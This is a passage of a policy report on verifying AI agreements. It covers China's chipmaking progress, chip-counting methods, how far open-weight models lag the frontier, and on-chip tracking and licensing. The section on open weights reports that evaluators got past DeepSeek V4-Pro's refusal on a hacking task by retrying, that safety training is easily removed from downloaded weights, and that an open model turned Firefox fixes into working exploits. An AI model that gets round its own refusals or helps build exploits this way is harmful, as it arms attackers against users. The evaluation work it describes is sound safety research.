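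Later reports suggest a longer wait for a commercial machine. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026, and that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use light sources of at least 250 watts. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

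These dates can be reconciled, because making a test chip is much easier than building a machine a factory can depend on. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't sell the first chips made with EUV until 2019. Chinese engineers will probably need less than 18 years, since they are copying a machine that already exists. But even if they make a test chip in 2030, reliable mass production could easily take until the mid-2030s.

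Until then, Chinese factories depend on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as the Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged in ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). DUV machines can print fine circuits if the factory exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. ASML dominates this market too. But *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin) reports that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, began mass-producing DUV machines in 2026. It reportedly plans to make about five this year and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at 130 a year.

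TSMC fabricates most advanced designs, so its production records would cover nearly all of the world's supply. The main Chinese alternative is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown that placed N+3 in the 7-nanometer class, which TSMC introduced in 2018. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometers this decade.

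SemiAnalysis, a research firm, conservatively estimated in 2025 that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and more advanced chips would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis also thinks Huawei's own factories could soon rival SMIC's. But in July 2026, 15 Chinese chip designers were competing for SMIC's limited capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

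A count of wafers does not give a count of chips, because defects ruin part of every wafer. A common approximation for the yield, the share of pieces that work, is

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of each piece. Outsiders can only estimate SMIC's yield. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies a *D* of 0.26. At that defect rate, 35% of the 400-square-millimeter pieces in an Ascend 950 would work, compared with 18% of the 665-square-millimeter pieces in the older 910C. Huawei probably made the pieces smaller for this reason. SMIC is also slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites an estimate from JP Morgan that a finished Ascend takes about eight months, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC.

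AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of stacks, so a verifier can estimate the number of AI chips from memory sales and compare it with the designers' figures.

HBM is now the main limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks in late 2024, just before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, but SemiAnalysis projects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028.

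Designers can also avoid HBM altogether, which makes the memory count less reliable. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use slower, more common memory. MIRI's revised registration rule counts only HBM, so read literally, it would let an owner run 31 of these Ascend chips unregistered, although together they have about 4,000 gigabytes of other memory.

The last step is advanced packaging, in which a factory joins processors and memory into a finished chip. TSMC leads here as well. Inspectors could compare the parts going in with the chips coming out, and give each chip an identity before it ships. But packaging is one of China's stronger steps, because Chinese companies have decades of experience and export controls do not explicitly cover many of the tools for bonding one chip on top of another.

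Huawei wants to use those tools to get around its lack of EUV. It plans to stack layers of circuitry in its AI chips from 2030 and hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031. If this works, control over EUV will matter less even before China has its own EUV machines. Epoch AI expects such chips to use more power and have lower yields than single-layer chips of the same density. Stacking is also much harder with large, hot AI chips than with the phone chips Huawei is practicing on.

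### How many chips China could make

Epoch AI's projections for Huawei's output are small compared with Nvidia's expected output, which approaches 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, but they look larger compared with a fixed compute threshold. The last column gives the number of 90-day runs that Huawei's output could support at once.

| Year | Assumption about memory | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Simultaneous 10^26 FLOP runs |
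|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Chinese, stockpiled and smuggled | 880,000 | 27 |
| 2028 | Chinese only | about 1 million | 31 |
| 2028 | Chinese plus ten times as much smuggled | 11 million | 340 |
| 2030 | Very rapid Chinese expansion | 12–18 million | 375–560 |

Epoch AI calls the smuggling scenario implausibly large, since the memory would cost over $40 billion. The figures also describe theoretical performance. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. On the other hand, the table leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) also reports that Huawei has brought forward its next AI chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

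Chinese chip output is harder to predict after 2030 because it will depend on whether stacking succeeds and when Chinese EUV machines become reliable. China could have a complete supply chain of its own by about 2035 if both go well, but SMIC could spend the early 2030s making more chips of roughly today's density if both go badly. In either case, China should be able to make enough chips for many threshold-size runs without foreign help.

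### New plants in cooperating countries

Governments elsewhere are also paying companies to build chip plants. In Arizona, TSMC began making 4-nanometer chips in late 2024, and Intel started production on its most advanced process in 2025. Japan's state-backed Rapidus produced its first 2-nanometer test transistors in 2025 and aimed for mass production in 2027. Intel uses EUV lithography at a plant in Ireland, but the plant TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make older kinds of chips, mostly for cars and industry. India's first large plant, a Tata project in Gujarat, is due to start with 28-nanometer chips, which are several generations too old for competitive AI hardware.

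More plants mean more inspections, but a plant that opens its records adds only a small error to the total chip count. Suppose ten declared plants each make 3 million H100-equivalents a year and inspectors lose track of 0.1% at each. The missing chips would equal 30,000 H100s, nearly enough for one 10^26 FLOP run. If a plant is outside the agreement, inspectors have to estimate its entire output. Epoch AI's central estimate puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, but the share could be as high as 6%. The gap between those figures is around 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 16 such runs, even though analysts follow Huawei more closely than almost any other chip company.

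Even a cooperative manufacturer can be deceived about its customers. In 2024 Huawei obtained roughly $500 million of advanced wafers from TSMC through another company, despite US export controls. Verifiers of an agreement would need to check who orders chips as well as how many each plant makes.

### What outsiders can know about China's chips

When China imported its AI chips, foreign governments could estimate how many it had from the sellers' records. Domestic production removes that source. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in 2026 that Chinese organizations had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

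| Source | Median estimate in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Chinese-made chips are harder to count than legal imports but easier than smuggled ones, because several Chinese designers report their sales and some plan to list on stock exchanges. So outsiders have lost only a fairly modest amount of information so far, but they will probably lose more. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production depends heavily on tracing foreign memory and foreign-made processors, and those traces disappear as Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones. Beijing could also tell Chinese companies to stop publishing figures.

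China could also declare any advanced chip factories it builds and let others inspect them. A country that relies on smuggled chips has no production to declare and little reason to admit what it owns. If China and the United States both have advanced factories, each can demand access to the other's on equal terms, and new chips from both could carry tracking features.

Outsiders could roughly check a declaration against their own estimates. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

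Inspectors at a declared plant would have to monitor more than the wafers, because the operator could understate its yield. Suppose a plant declares an output of a million Ascend 950s a year and reports that 35% of the dies cut from its wafers work, when 40% do. It could secretly keep another 140,000 chips, equal to about 72,000 H100s and enough for two 10^26 FLOP runs. To prevent this, inspectors would need to see the test results and confirm that the plant destroyed the rejects. They would also need other evidence about chips made before inspections began.

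### Whether a state could hide a chip plant

A full-sized leading-edge plant would be very hard to hide. It draws 100 megawatts or more, needs thousands of workers, and uses large amounts of purified water and specialized chemicals, some of which come from only a few suppliers. If the plant used ASML's EUV machines, ASML would know where they were and would have to service them. A plant with Chinese machines would avoid ASML's involvement but would still need the building, power and staff.

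The Shenzhen project is the best evidence that China could hide part of this work. Recruits worked under false names with fake identity cards, teams did not know what other teams were doing, and intermediaries disguised who was buying parts. Although the wider effort involved thousands of engineers, the public did not learn of the prototype until Reuters described it, months after its completion. But the project was a laboratory with one machine that had made no chips, and people with knowledge of it eventually talked to reporters. Journalists also identified Aishengna, which has no website and has published nothing about its operations. They did so about three years after its founding, partly by matching its address with that of another lithography company.

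However, a violator would not need a full-sized plant. Matching the computing power of 32,000 H100s would take about 64,000 Ascend 950s, each containing two processor dies. A standard wafer holds around 140 of these dies, and at a 35% yield about 50 would work, so the batch would take roughly 2,500 wafers. At its estimated advanced capacity, SMIC could produce that many in little more than a day.

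A secret pilot line could make 2,500 wafers in a year at a little over 200 a month. It would use far less power and space than a commercial plant, but it would still need at least one of every kind of machine and a team experienced enough to run them, and its yield would probably be lower. Diverting chips from a large plant would be simpler, because the machines and workers would already be there for legitimate production. Verifiers should therefore probably worry more about misreported production at known sites than about a secret factory on the scale of TSMC's.

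### Chips already outside legal channels

Even perfect factory inspections would miss chips that have already disappeared from legal sales records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, roughly a third of the country's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000 (140,000 for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025). Both estimates have such wide ranges that the difference between their medians means little.

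Each estimate depends on fragments of evidence. For 2024, ChinaTalk relied on the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, the figures implied about 100,000 H100s in total, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's own simulation for 2025 first gave a median of 240,000. The median rose by 30% after news of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, so a few more undiscovered cases of that size would change the total considerably.

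Trade records independently support the reports of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Differences in how countries classify goods can create such gaps, but this one is consistent with smuggling on the scale that prosecutors and journalists describe. A verifier could make the same comparison for other countries without anyone's permission.

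Governments also have to act on what investigators find. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported claims that leaders of the US Commerce Department had obstructed smuggling cases and that some investigators turned to the FBI instead. If the claims are true, some chips are missing more because of a lack of political will than because of a technical inability to find them.

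Remote access raises a different problem. Owners could accurately register all of the million H100-equivalents that Chinese organizations may use abroad, and the registry would still not show who is using them.

### Export controls as a protection and a motive

US export controls have helped keep chip production concentrated. Sources told Reuters that restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the controls, partly because they stop Chinese firms from using foreign factories. The clearest evidence comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Much of Huawei's 2025 chip output relied on foreign HBM, and with only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

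Controls also give China a reason to replace foreign suppliers. One of Reuters' sources said that China wanted the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains." Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018 and restricted American business with Huawei in 2019, the year China began aggressively recruiting chip experts from abroad. Controls have since protected Chinese companies from competition at home. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei's AI chip sales were expected to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026 as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapsed.

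Export controls are unlikely to be the only cause of China's shift to domestic chips, because Beijing had already made chip self-sufficiency a goal in its 2015 industrial plan. More plausibly, they made the effort more urgent and better funded. Observers quoted in Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, call the shift irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. The article appeared in Chinese state media, which has an interest in portraying controls as futile, but China seems unlikely to abandon its factories now.

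Relaxing the export controls would help a verifier because legal imports are the best-documented part of China's stock. But it would also give China more computing capacity, and China could still keep developing its own chips. Sales would help verification more if each shipment required registering the chips and reporting where they went, but Washington can offer those terms only while China still wants foreign chips.

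## Open-weight models and the value of monitoring development

Chip registries, satellite images and factory inspections can help show who is training a powerful model, but they don't restrict access to a model that has already been published. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a capable one is public, a government that has promised not to train such models can get the same capability without breaking its promise, so even perfect verification of that promise would not keep the capability from anyone.

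The new owner can also train the model further for a particular purpose, which usually takes far less compute than building it, and can remove its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the problem in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but these measures all depend on controlling access. Anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got past the refusal without any retraining, by trying a few more times.

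Monitoring development can keep a capability scarce only until an open-weight model has it, so the value of monitoring depends on how long that takes.

### How far open models lag

For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

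On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models with a score of 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By then, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached 337. The capability was available only in closed models for the first 64 of those days, which is the more useful figure for anyone preparing defenses.

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This suggests open models' scores on public tests somewhat overstate their abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate estimates for hacking and for a visual reasoning test based on furniture assembly.

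| What the estimate measures | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Broad index, at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release | Raschka, November 2026 | 2 months |
| Broad index, average since January | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Visual reasoning | Epoch AI, September 2026 | 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

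It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025, so that gap had narrowed by July. But Epoch AI's estimate for overall capability was three months in October 2025 and four the following May. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to Artificial Analysis's headline index in June and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days using a different index from the same firm. Dborin had doubted the prediction from the start, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

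Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. These rates probably won't continue, because open-model developers can copy known methods and train on the leading models' outputs, but will have less left to copy as they get closer.

Capabilities take longer to reach a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate is more than a year old, and Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be longer because developers tune small models for particular benchmarks more often than large ones.

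Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too big for a gaming card. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has the same base as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, the parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100s. MIRI's proposed treaty would require registration at a limit of 16 H100s, just below that. A registry could therefore still identify many of the machines able to run the best open models, but it wouldn't show which of them were doing so. Once a model small enough for a gaming card has the same ability, registering the hardware that can run it will no longer be practical.

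### How Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills

Moonshot tried to make its new Kimi model less dangerous by removing hacking-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

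*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%, so people could already download a model that did better on this test.

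For a harder kind of test, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new ranges. No open model had done so before. Long attacks depend heavily on general coding and planning skill, which Moonshot had kept, so removing hacking data may limit them less than it limits the writing of single exploits.

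The cuts may also be reversible. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, and K3's weights were already public. Another developer with enough chips could start from either model and put the hacking exercises back into the training. This would take far less computation than training a model from scratch, but Moonshot has not said how much. That figure would help a verifier decide how small a training run to look for.

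### A six-month lag and a twelve-month response

Suppose open models trail the frontier by 6 months, and governments need 12 months to detect a violation and do something about it. Both periods start on the day a violator finishes a secret model. If development elsewhere continues at its usual pace, then

months protected = violator's lead over the frontier + open lag − response time.

If the secret model only matches the best closed model, its lead is zero and the result is 0 + 6 − 12 = −6. By the time governments act, anyone will have been able to download an equally capable model for six months. Taking away the violator's copy would then achieve almost nothing.

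If the secret model is a year ahead of the frontier, the result is 12 + 6 − 12 = 6 months. The violator has had the model to itself for a year, but governments can still keep the capability from it, and from anyone it might otherwise have shared the model with, for six months. With these numbers, enforcement protects only capabilities more than six months beyond the frontier. Cutting the response time to three months would protect a model at the frontier for three months, so faster detection is worth more as the open lag gets shorter.

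A late response would still have some value in the first case. It could stop the violator's next training run and limit the number of chips available to run the model. A published model gives everyone the same abilities, but the number of copies they can run depends on how many chips they have, so an army that wants a million automated hackers still needs a large data center.

The result also changes if an agreement freezes the frontier and binds open developers too. Everything below the limit would be public within about six months. Models above the limit would stay scarce as long as everyone complied, so catching a violator after a year would still be worthwhile. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so more developers outside the agreement would eventually be able to train and publish models above the limit.

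### Restricting publication

An agreement could cover publication as well as training. Open publication is easy to detect, since a developer that wants people to download a model has to tell them where it is. The leading publishers are mostly in China and the United States, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of the strongest open models. Even delaying publication would help. If developers waited an extra 12 months, the open lag in the example would rise to 18 months, and a 12-month response would protect a frontier model for 6 months instead of none.

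Neither government seems close to such a rule. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. China's draft export controls from October would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that look for software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, but AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already released as open source. Governments also have good reasons to hesitate, because people can run open models without sending their data to a foreign company and some safety research needs access to the weights.

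A rule against publishing model weights would be easier to check than to enforce. A state could leak a model anonymously, and everyone would see the violation but might not know who was responsible. A single theft from a company that had followed the rule would do the same damage. The rule would also leave Kimi K3.1 Pro and every earlier release in circulation.

Some developers already withhold their best models without any agreement requiring it. Meta led open models in 2024, but Epoch AI lists its 2026 model Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through their developers' interfaces. Other companies are becoming more open, as Amazon's release of Ergo shows. Closed developers also have models that nobody outside the company can use. Raschka notes that these developers may have reached a given score before the public dates in the comparison, so the true gap between the frontier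 and the best open model is probably longer than 64 days.

Withholding a model from release gives governments more time, but only if they know the model exists. If a company tests a model internally for six months and then releases it, outside defenders could have only about two months before an open model catches up. A company that is losing customers may also decide to release a model it had planned to withhold.

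### Whether high running costs make open weights less important

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a different reason why publication could matter less. If developers improve results mainly through longer inference, downloading the weights would provide only part of the capability, and every user would have to pay for the rest. An open model that needed a lot of extra inference would be less useful to download and also less dangerous.

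The argument works well for uses that need many copies of a model. It is weaker for a criminal or a weapons laboratory with a few valuable tasks. Ord points out that users can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on one hard problem and nothing extra on the others. Current prices would deter few such users. In AISI's tests, a long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred attempts with the DeepSeek model would cost $119, although it was the least capable of the three.

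High costs also do not last. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that is 100 times too expensive for an attacker becomes affordable in less than two years.

Ord also recognizes that inference used during training has different effects, because developers run the computation once and build the result into the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro looks more like this case. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's gains to much more reinforcement learning, and everyone who downloads the model benefits without repeating that training. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to keep counting the chips that run models, but not to stop worrying about the weights developers publish.

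### Capabilities that only closed models have

Open models matter less if the abilities that governments fear most exist only at the frontier. Hacking tests offer some evidence that they do. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 failed to run its own code through flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models ran their own code on 20 of the 41 on average, TechInformed reported. The closed models had their safeguards switched off for the test, so a member of the public would not have got the same help.

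The two groups still perform differently on the hardest test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, both of these closed OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, presumably the same one.

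But this kind of advantage has not lasted long. In July, AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring. By November, anyone could download a model that matched the best closed models from June. GPT-6 Astra was available by mid-September. If open models lag by four to seven months, one would solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027.

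### Monitoring to gain time

Even if a capability will become public within months, governments can use that time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Baker and colleagues proposed using verification for the same purpose.

However, knowing about a weakness is not enough to protect users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The fixes were already visible in Firefox's public code, so the model could use them to locate the flaws. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already fixed the flaws, but users were still exposed because the fixes became public before the update reached them.

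Open models can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organizations inspect their own software, including old, neglected systems. That makes a long delay in publication less attractive as a response to hacking than to a danger with no practical defense. If Scher and colleagues are right that some biological weapons may have no defense, delaying publication by a few extra months may achieve very little against them.

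An agreement meant to gain time would need different checks from one meant to prevent a capability. Inspectors would have to learn what a new model can do as soon as its developer finishes it, because the preparation time starts then, not when the model goes on sale. They would need to protect closed weights against theft, which would end that time at once. They would also need to test each new open model on private tasks, so that governments know how much time they usually have. This testing is fairly easy, since anyone can examine a published model without its developer's permission. Outsiders can measure what the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro can do, but not how much Moonshot's cuts removed, because the uncut version is not public.

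Someone would also have to check whether defenses are ready before open models catch up. If open models usually catch up in six months and hospitals take nine months to install security updates, those hospitals would be exposed for three months even if every frontier developer were perfectly monitored. Governments could close that gap by detecting new capabilities earlier or delaying publication, but faster updates would work even if the next capable model came from a developer outside any agreement.

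## Security features built into chips

An on-chip mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) that reports or limits how the owner uses the chip. If such features were reliable, a verifier could check millions of chips without visiting them, and a secret data center would need chips whose features someone had defeated. Simple versions exist today, but few could withstand a determined government. Any new feature also spreads only as fast as new chips replace old ones.

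### Identity, attestation and confidential computing

Almost every proposal starts by giving each chip an identity. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip and keeps a matching public key on file. A verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns an attestation, which is a statement containing that number and a fingerprint of the chip's firmware, signed with the secret key. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation, and any change to the firmware changes the fingerprint. A valid attestation shows that the secret key was used just now, but the signer may not be the chip if someone has copied the key, at the factory or afterward.

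Nvidia already sells chips that support the attestation behind its location software, but only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips do, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The older H100s would need some other check.

Confidential computing runs a program that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and attests to which program is running. Two governments could approve a test program together and run it on one side's secret model, so that the tester learns only the result and the developer never sees the questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest also confirming that the tested model has the same code and weights as the model in everyday use, which would catch a developer that submitted a weaker one. Nvidia has offered confidential computing since the H100. Confidential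 computing can show that an approved program ran on particular chips, provided the encryption isn't broken and the keys stay secret, but not what other chips were doing.

### Location from signal delay

A location check works out how far a chip could be from a server by timing the chip's signed reply:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds / 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because signals can't travel faster than light. It therefore can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. The chip is probably much closer than that limit, since signals in fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and equipment adds further delay.

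Delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A chip in its permitted location may therefore fail the check if its network is slow, but a smuggler cannot pass the check by delaying a chip's response. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a small device near the permitted server.

Checks of a chip's location are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported by Voltgrid News. That is precise enough to tell which country a chip is in, the main concern of export controls, but not whether it is still in the building where inspectors counted it, since several data centers may lie within 20 miles of each other. The checks also cannot identify who is using a chip, so they would miss a foreign customer renting it remotely. Their advantages are that they need no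 site visit and can reveal only a chip's general location.

### Operating licenses and limits on links

A chip with a renewable operating license stops working, or slows down, unless it regularly receives a new signed permission. A chip that disappears from a registry would then become useless without anyone having to find it. This works only if the owner can't bypass the check or reset the chip's clock, and the issuer keeps its signing key safe. Such licenses remain a proposal for AI chips. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses for advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

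Licenses would have to be short to enforce a low compute threshold. For example, 13,000 current chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. If they vanished just after receiving 30-day licenses, they could still perform 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, over three times the European threshold. Keeping them below that threshold would require licenses of nine days or less. But with such short licenses, a network failure or a political dispute could quickly shut down compliant data centers.

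Limits on the links between chips are meant to allow some kinds of work and prevent others. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside, which could carry text but not training updates. They thought modest changes to existing technology would be enough, combined with physical access and monitoring. Inspectors would not need to see any code to confirm that the chips could not efficiently join a larger training run. The limit must be built into hardware that the owner cannot replace, and hidden cables must be prevented.

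Low-communication training has made this bandwidth cap less secure than it looked in 2024. If each of the 128 chips produces 500 tokens of text a second at 32 bits per token, together they need an outside connection of about 2 megabits a second. Sending a full 32-bit update for a model with 400 billion parameters at that speed would take 72 days, which rules out ordinary training. With the 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B, it would take 12 hours. If the chips are as fast as H100s and exchange updates only every 500 steps, with a million tokens per step, they have about 6.5 hours of computing to do between exchanges. By computing and sending at the same time, they could train at roughly half speed. The savings from compression and less frequent exchanges may not combine fully in practice, but the cap no longer leaves a comfortable margin.

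A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip may contact. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could fit one version to existing chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, ran a grant round for this kind of work in 2024. A verifier would learn far more from FlexHEG than from a location check, but a memory snapshot can contain a company's most valuable secrets, so the chip's owner, as well as the verifier, would have to trust the secure processor.

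### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

The first large deployment is coming from export controls rather than a treaty. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. These companies will be able to use the results in audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool uses server data and communication delays to estimate location (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses.

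Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Negotiators plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed to attach them, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The measures had not become law as of December 4, but they probably will, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

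The Chip Security Act may require less technology than its name suggests. Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", but periodic audits at the customer's site would count as one. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before an audit. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to decide whether to require them, so a law passed this month might not produce them until the end of 2030.

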